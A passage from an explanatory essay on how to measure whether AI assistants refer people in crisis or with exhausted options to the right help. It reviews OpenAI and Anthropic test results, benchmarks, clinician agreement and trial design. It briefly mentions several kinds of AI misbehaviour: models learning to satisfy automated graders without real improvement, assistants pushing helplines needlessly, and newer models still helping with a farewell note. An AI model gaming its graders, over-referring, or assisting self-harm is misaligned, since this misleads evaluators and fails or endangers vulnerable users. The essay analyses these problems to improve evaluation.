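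As with the suicide classifier's flags, precision depends on how common real cases are. If only one in every 100 conversations called for a referral, Model B's precision would drop from 85% to about 8%. Recall and specificity carry over better to real use, provided the test cases are about as hard as real ones. Measuring them reliably also takes enough cases. With only 80 people needing a referral, a measured recall of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 91%.

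So far, a referral has counted as correct if the person needed one. Suppose that in 20 of its 68 correct referrals, Model B named an office that had already turned the person away. Then only 48 of its 80 referrals are warranted, and only 48 of the 80 people who needed a referral got one they could use. Precision and recall both fall to 60%. Developers should use this stricter count for last-hope appeals.

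### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a similar number that showed emotional reliance. Automated graders checked the replies against the company's taxonomies. That December, Anthropic reported three tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on suicide and self-harm. The table compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version, and Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.1.

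| Test | Earlier model | New model | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | How often replies fail in ordinary use |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | Whether users went on to talk to anyone |
| Anthropic, single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | Anything Claude could learn only by asking |
| Anthropic, whole conversations | 56% | 86% | Which part of Claude's behaviour was at fault |
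| Anthropic, continuing troubled real conversations | 36% | 91% | How Claude behaves from the start of a chat |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make its models fail, so its 91% score doesn't measure how often suicidal users get a good reply. The true rate of bad replies could be much lower than 9%.

The two Claude models score almost the same on Anthropic's single-message test but 30 points apart on the test of whole conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have missed most of the improvement, and could just as easily miss a decline. Single-message tests are particularly unsuitable for last-hope appeals because people often don't mention what they have already tried until someone asks.

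In the whole-conversation test, Anthropic checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and provides resources "without being overbearing". An assistant that keeps pushing a helpline could therefore lose marks. But a single score covers all of these behaviours, so two models could both get 86% even if one mentions helplines too often and the other too rarely.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. This figure covers refusals, not referrals, so it doesn't measure the specificity of referrals. A model that answered a historian's question about suicide and then added a crisis number would not have refused the request, so even Model A could score well.

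The test with real conversations works like Anthropic's test for sycophancy in old chats. It uses mental health conversations that people shared through the feedback button, including some that older Claude models handled badly. It shows whether Claude can recover from a poor start. It can't include anyone who closed the app in frustration without sending feedback.

Later results have been less even. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which reports the models' safety tests, describes some regressions in replies about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these by updating the Claude app's system prompt. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, but that its replies could be too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies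 to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The July and September findings cover many subjects besides suicide, but they are a good reason to rerun every test on each new model.

Fixing the system prompt affects only Claude's own app, and may not always be enough there. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, compared apps with APIs in August 2026 and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. Its conclusion was about several companies' models, while Anthropic was describing particular faults in its own, so both could be right. Developers should test the product people use as well as the model behind it.

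### How far experts agree

The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. If each reply has a correct rating, and clinicians miss it independently and equally often, then each clinician is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Even a perfect model would then score only 82% to 87% if a single clinician graded it.

A score of 97% therefore means that the replies matched OpenAI's taxonomy, as applied by its automated graders, not that nearly every clinician would approve of nearly every reply. OpenAI also uses the taxonomies to teach its models, so a model could learn to satisfy the graders without improving as much in other ways.

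OpenAI's own figures give some support to this worry. On emotional reliance, the graders found that failures fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, while clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the graders compared the new model with the August GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Still, the gap is large enough to be worth investigating before anyone relies on the higher figure.

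Developers can have three experts label each test conversation, then report the disputed conversations separately, because averaging the labels would hide real disagreements about what an assistant should do. Professional chatbot assessors also disagree about this, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) illustrates.

Testers from Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, posed as 13- to 17-year-olds while using Claude in January and February 2026. Claude is for adults only, but young people can lie about their age. The testers found Claude's response to crises strong and consistent. It offered crisis resources and kept pointing teenagers towards parents, doctors and counsellors.

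Claude did less well with sensitive questions that weren't emergencies. The assessment concludes that it can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer, and that it often gets the balance wrong. Because it didn't know the teenager, it could sound too sure of itself or offer generic support that missed the problem. For someone making a last-hope appeal, getting this balance right matters more than whether a helpline number appeared. However, the finding rests on testers' judgement of individual conversations, and the models have since changed.

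The assessment criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in sensitive conversations that should lead quickly to human care, and praises a reply in which Claude told a tester with symptoms of psychosis, who was refusing help, that it would not keep engaging. By contrast, Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study whose safety criteria, drawn up by four mental health professionals, include inviting the person to continue the conversation. Both views can be defended. Claude might rightly refuse to discuss a delusion any further while still asking how frightened the person is. But a benchmark that rewards only one of these will give lower scores to assistants that do the other.

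### How studies and benchmarks count referrals

The simplest method is to check whether a referral occurred. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed 131,484 conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling or company. A small Claude model read each transcript and judged, yes or no, whether the assistant had redirected the user to "authoritative sources, experts, or professionals" (Anthropic, *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"*, 2025).

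A crisis line, a lawyer and an academic paper all count as a yes. The question doesn't cover whether the user needed the referral, could afford it or had already tried it, so Model A would score 100%. In the final check by human raters, Anthropic validated three other labels, including whether Claude pushed back, but not this one. Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently" referred people in counselling conversations, but this could reflect good judgement or a habit of referring people automatically. Adding three questions about need, access and past attempts would help considerably in distinguishing the two.

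HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, comes closer. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, and 262 physicians helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). About a tenth of the conversations concern emergency referrals, including emergencies, cases that aren't urgent, and cases where the urgency depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. A model can therefore lose points for sending someone to hospital needlessly as well as for missing a heart attack.

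HealthBench still mainly tests whether the advice has the right urgency, not whether the patient can follow it. The model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so the test ends before the patient can respond. The overall score combines referrals with accuracy, completeness and tone, so a developer has to look at the referral items separately. Even then, the same advice can pass or fail depending on how the graders record it, as the dispute over answer formats in triage tests showed.

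OpenAI and others have since built tests with more mental health content. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a subset of HealthBench that clinicians have reviewed, and it uses models from more than one company as judges. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI points out that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, while the new one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. That should help, because a test needs plenty of conversations where the best reply includes no referral.

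Participants in Saltz and Leibowicz's March 2026 workshop broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. One independent alternative comes from Spring Health, which provides mental health care through employers. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one model plays a user, a chatbot replies for up to 30 turns, and another model judges the whole conversation. The simulated users follow 100 written personas, of which 30 each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten are at no risk.

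The judge answers up to 35 short questions, starting with those about the most serious failures. They cover whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and was honest about the limits of AI. Breaking the judgement into short questions helps people agree. Trained clinicians using the rubric reached an agreement of 0.77, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's plain percentages, so 0.77 indicates much better agreement than 77% would. The result shows that clinicians can apply the rubric consistently, but doesn't establish that its rules are right.

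VERA-MH includes ten risk-free personas, but if the judge finds no suicide risk in a conversation, it marks the categories as not relevant and stops. A chatbot therefore loses no points for sending a risk-free user to a crisis line, so the score misses Model A's fault even though these personas could reveal it. Belli and colleagues could change this fairly easily by having the judge check those conversations for needless referrals.

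The simulated users may also offer a way to measure abandonment. They could leave if they felt they would get nothing more from the chatbot, and many did so in apparent frustration. Counting how often users at risk leave before they have any plan for the night would give developers an early sign that replies are too vague or repetitive. But simulated users may lose patience at different points than people do, so developers would need to compare the results with real conversations.

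Transluce's evaluation is much larger, with 157 simulated users, 77 versions of various models and more than 50,000 conversations. Newer models were much better than older ones at connecting people with human support, but they still helped with some tasks that should have raised concern, such as writing a farewell note. The simulated users were in crisis, so the rise in referrals is evidence of better recall. It doesn't show whether precision rose or fell, because measuring that would require users who were not in crisis.

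Nix (2026) is less favourable, reporting in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The chatbots in the September audit by Nepal and colleagues did make referrals, but the simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts outright. Such results probably depend heavily on how openly the test users describe their danger.

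### Users who have already tried the usual services

None of the benchmarks described here appears to be designed around people who have exhausted the usual services. VERA-MH partly addresses this by including personas who differ in their access to mental health care and in how isolated they are. The simulated user in the September audit never explained a refusal, so a chatbot couldn't show that it had chosen a better referral.

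A developer could build such a test from groups of nearly identical conversations. The conversations in each group would start with the same appeal but differ in one fact about what the person has tried. Here is a group for the tenant with a hearing on Thursday.

| What the tenant adds | What the assistant should suggest |
|---|---|
| "I haven't asked anyone yet." | The legal aid office |
| "Legal aid says I earn too much." | The court's self-help centre |
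| "Legal aid wanted a payslip and I didn't have one." | The same legal aid office, with the payslip |
| "I've tried them both and I'm due in court in an hour." | No new office, but help with what to tell the judge |

If a model replied "contact legal aid" every time, the answer to Anthropic's question about redirection would be yes in all four rows, although only the first reply would be right. A model that never referred anyone would also get only one row right, because only the last row calls for no referral. To get all four right, a model has to base its reply on what the person wrote. This standard is demanding, because a model that got each version right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in only about half of the groups.

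Legal aid staff should write the expected answers for the tenant's case, and debt advisers should write them for the debtor's, since few clinicians know which office takes which case. The test should also include a fixed directory of services and opening hours. Otherwise a correct answer could become wrong within months because an office had closed.

### Whether a referral helped

A grader can approve a referral that the user never follows up. To find out whether the referral helped, researchers have to learn what happened after the conversation, and this evidence is scarce. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

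| Outcome | How to measure it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person reached help | Ask them a week later, or give them a code to quote when they contact the service | People who are doing badly may not answer |
| The help made a difference | Use records of default judgments or debts repaid, or a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts | Other events also affect the result |
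| The person later relied on the assistant less | Ask whom they last talked to about the problem, and compare their use over several weeks | They may have stopped because they gave up |

Companies may want to use the mood of a conversation instead, because they can measure it without contacting anybody. But it would be a dangerous measure of safety, because someone may become calm after deciding to die. In its study of supportive conversations, Anthropic compared people's first three messages with their last three and found that they usually ended slightly more positive. It had instructed the model to score only the tone, which makes sense in a study of tone, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't draw conclusions about people's well-being and that it had no long-term data.

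A fall in the number of messages is weak evidence that a referral worked, because someone who used to write at 3 a.m. and has stopped may be talking to their sister, may have moved to another chatbot or may have died. Researchers could ask users, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, and also whether they had discussed any with a human that week.

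### How to test this in a fair trial

Outcomes alone don't show what the assistant contributed, and the survey of people who had turned to an AI in a crisis had the same weakness. A randomised trial could measure the assistant's contribution, but it would be wrong to withhold a crisis number from suicidal people to see what happened to them.

Researchers can run a trial without withholding referrals from anyone. Both groups could get a good standard reply that includes a helpline number, and one group could also get help with using it, such as a question about what might stop them and a draft of what to say. A trial is easiest to justify when informed people disagree about which reply is better. One good question to test is whether to repeat a referral that someone has declined, because chatbots already differ widely on it.

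Adults should consent in advance, perhaps through the app's settings, because it is hard to weigh up a consent form in the middle of a crisis. Anyone in immediate danger should leave the randomised part of the trial and get the most complete help available. An independent board should check the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Researchers could sensibly begin with debt and housing, where a poor reply is less likely to lead to a death and they can check many of the results in public records.

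With participants' consent, a clinician could phone anyone whose follow-up answers suggest they are in danger. The calls might help both groups, which would make the difference between them harder to detect. They are still worth making, and the researchers can allow for this effect by recruiting more people.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of people follow up an ordinary referral and 12.3% follow up an improved one, the same relative gain as in the 2019 trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group. If half of the participants didn't answer the follow-up questions, researchers would have to recruit nearly 12,000 people in total. Google's *SymptomAI* trial was larger than that, so a large company could run one of this size.

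Such a trial is unlikely to show that an assistant prevents deaths. Even if one participant in 1,000 would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and the better reply prevented a fifth of those deaths, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group. They would have to measure instead whether people reached help, made a safety plan or attempted suicide, all of which are imperfect guides to who survives.

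Participants at the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party could store sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. A trial could use the same arrangement, so that neither the company nor the helpline would need to keep a file linking someone's conversations during a crisis to their later medical or court records.

Recruiting only through an app's settings would favour confident users who trust the company. Legal aid offices and clinics could also invite people they have just turned away, while still giving them the usual information. Those people are much more likely to make a last-hope appeal, and the trial would show whether an assistant can find them help that the office could not.
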